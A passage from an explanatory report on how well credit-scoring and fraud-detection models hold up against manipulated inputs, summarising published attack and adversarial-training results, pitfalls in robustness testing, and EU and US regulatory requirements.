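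Average precision, which summarises how well a detector finds fraud without flagging honest buyers, was 0.892 before the attack. It fell to 0.434 when the attack could add 20 interactions and to 0.238 when it could add 30. An attack with a Euclidean budget of 6 lowered it to about 0.21. Even for fraudulent buyers who already had some interactions (377 on average), adding 20 more evaded the detector in 54% of the cases it would otherwise have caught.

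Two thirds of the fraudulent transactions came from buyers with no recorded interactions. These were easier to disguise, and adding 20 interactions succeeded 85% of the time. Part of the reason may be that the detector used the logarithm of one plus each count. The first interaction in a category raises this value by 0.69, while the 101st raises it by only 0.01. A linear score that uses logarithms of counts has the same weakness, so its budget should limit the number of added actions, not the change in the logarithm.

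After adversarial training, average precision stayed at 0.859 or higher under every attack, and on unaltered data it fell only from 0.892 to 0.890. The stronger attacks lowered average precision, but some of the weaker ones raised it above 0.890, so they clearly didn't find the worst changes. A better attack might do more damage, so 0.859 is best read as an upper limit on worst-case average precision. Taobao has used the training method since late 2018.

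Only one published result in this group comes from a live financial system, and it covers just 44 transactions. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) used a substitute model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to a real system that they don't identify. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six without a human check, a success rate of 13.6%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 27%. They don't state what kind of model the system used, so we can't count the result as evidence about linear scores.

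Most other recent work on credit covers nonlinear models. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested large pretrained models for tables alongside neural networks and decision trees, using Lending Club and other data, and found most of them easy to fool. *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring* (Schwab and Kriebel, 2026) studied transformers that read borrowers' descriptions of their loans. Small changes in wording that kept the meaning could alter the predictions substantially, and adversarial training reduced the problem without making the predictions worse. Replacing the text with a summary of its topics also gave more stable results. This finding is more useful for a linear score, which can include topic shares as ordinary features.

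*Explaining to defend* (Straus, Andreev and colleagues, 2026) combines two neural networks for peer-to-peer loans. The system uses SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features, to detect applications that look altered and send them to an adversarially trained network. On unaltered data, its AUC was 0.054 higher than that of the adversarially trained network alone, and it was equally robust under attack. A lender could do something similar with two linear scores, but would have to test the whole system against attack, including the detector, because an adversary could look for changes that the detector misses, leaving the application with the less robust score.

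### Signs of a bad test

An attack that never succeeds may be faulty. Cartella and colleagues first tried three standard attacks on gradient-boosted trees fitted to the German Credit data, and none ever succeeded. The attack software was set to stop as soon as the risk score fell below 0.5, but the model flagged any application scoring above 0.192. With the correct threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time. A lender that had stopped after the first run would have wrongly concluded that nobody could manipulate the model.

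A test that allows impossible applicants makes a score look weaker than it is. Cartella and colleagues corrected invalid values, such as negative counts and answers halfway between yes and no, and held constant four features that applicants can't change. Between 2% and 87% of the values that the attacks produced in these runs needed correcting, depending on the attack. The attacks still worked every time after the corrections.

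However, a change to a valid value may not be feasible. One successful attack lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 by changing only the status of the applicant's checking account, which a bank could often verify from its own records.

An attack on aggregated features is realistic only if real transactions could produce the altered values. Carminati and colleagues tried three standard attacks that changed such features directly. Two of them fooled a neural network at least 98% of the time, but there may be no set of transfers that would produce the altered values. Only 9% to 16% of the altered cases also fooled a random forest, even though the changes were large.

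Limits on transformed features cause a similar problem, as with the whitened income figures and the public card-payment data discussed earlier. Fok and colleagues report that 34 of the 36 altered frauds that evaded their logistic regression also evaded a random forest, but the sample is small and the altered records may not correspond to real payments.

The shape of the curve can also reveal a fault. For a linear score at a fixed threshold, the share of bad cases caught should never rise as the budget grows, but it did for Niewzwaag and colleagues' retrained scores. The share also should not level off permanently while the score still catches some bad cases whose features can move, but it did in Fok and colleagues' test.

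Unequal false-alarm rates are the easiest fault to overlook, and they may partly explain the small gains in Erdemir and colleagues' credit experiment. Precision, the share of flagged cases that really are bad, can't replace the false-alarm rate because it also depends on how many bad cases the model catches. In Fok and colleagues' test, precision fell from 17% to 11% because the model caught fewer frauds, while the number of false alarms stayed at roughly 440.

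A fixed number of alerts, like the 1% in Carminati and colleagues' study, suits a fraud team that can investigate only a limited number of cases, but the false-alarm rate then changes during the test. If a team checks 1,000 payments and an attack cuts the number of frauds among them from 600 to 200, false alarms rise from 400 to 800. The tester should report both the frauds caught and the false alarms at every budget.

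### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as a high-risk use, but lenders don't yet have to meet its requirements for such systems. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the deadline for most of these requirements to December 2, 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay.

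The delay changes little about what lenders will eventually have to do. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight are the same as before. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU has only gained time.

Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, is the part closest to this section's test. It requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and refers to measures against inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't prescribe an attack, budget or pass mark, so a lender has to justify its own. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Some scorecards may also be exempt from these duties if logistic regression doesn't count as AI under the Act.

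American rules are more general. Under Regulation B, a credit score that uses an applicant's age must be statistically sound, and the lender must revalidate it periodically. The regulation doesn't mention manipulated inputs. In 2011, bank supervisors issued nonbinding guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, which recommended testing models over a wide range of inputs, including extreme ones. Supervisors can revise it, so a bank should check the current version. No federal rule seems to require a worst-case manipulation test for credit scores.

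A lender that buys its score from another company may still have to test it. Mills notes that under the AI Act, a company takes on the original provider's duties if it substantially modifies someone else's system for a high-risk use or sells it under its own name. Refitting a purchased score's weights on different features could well count as a substantial modification, so the lender should keep the feature table, the budgets and the test curves for both versions.
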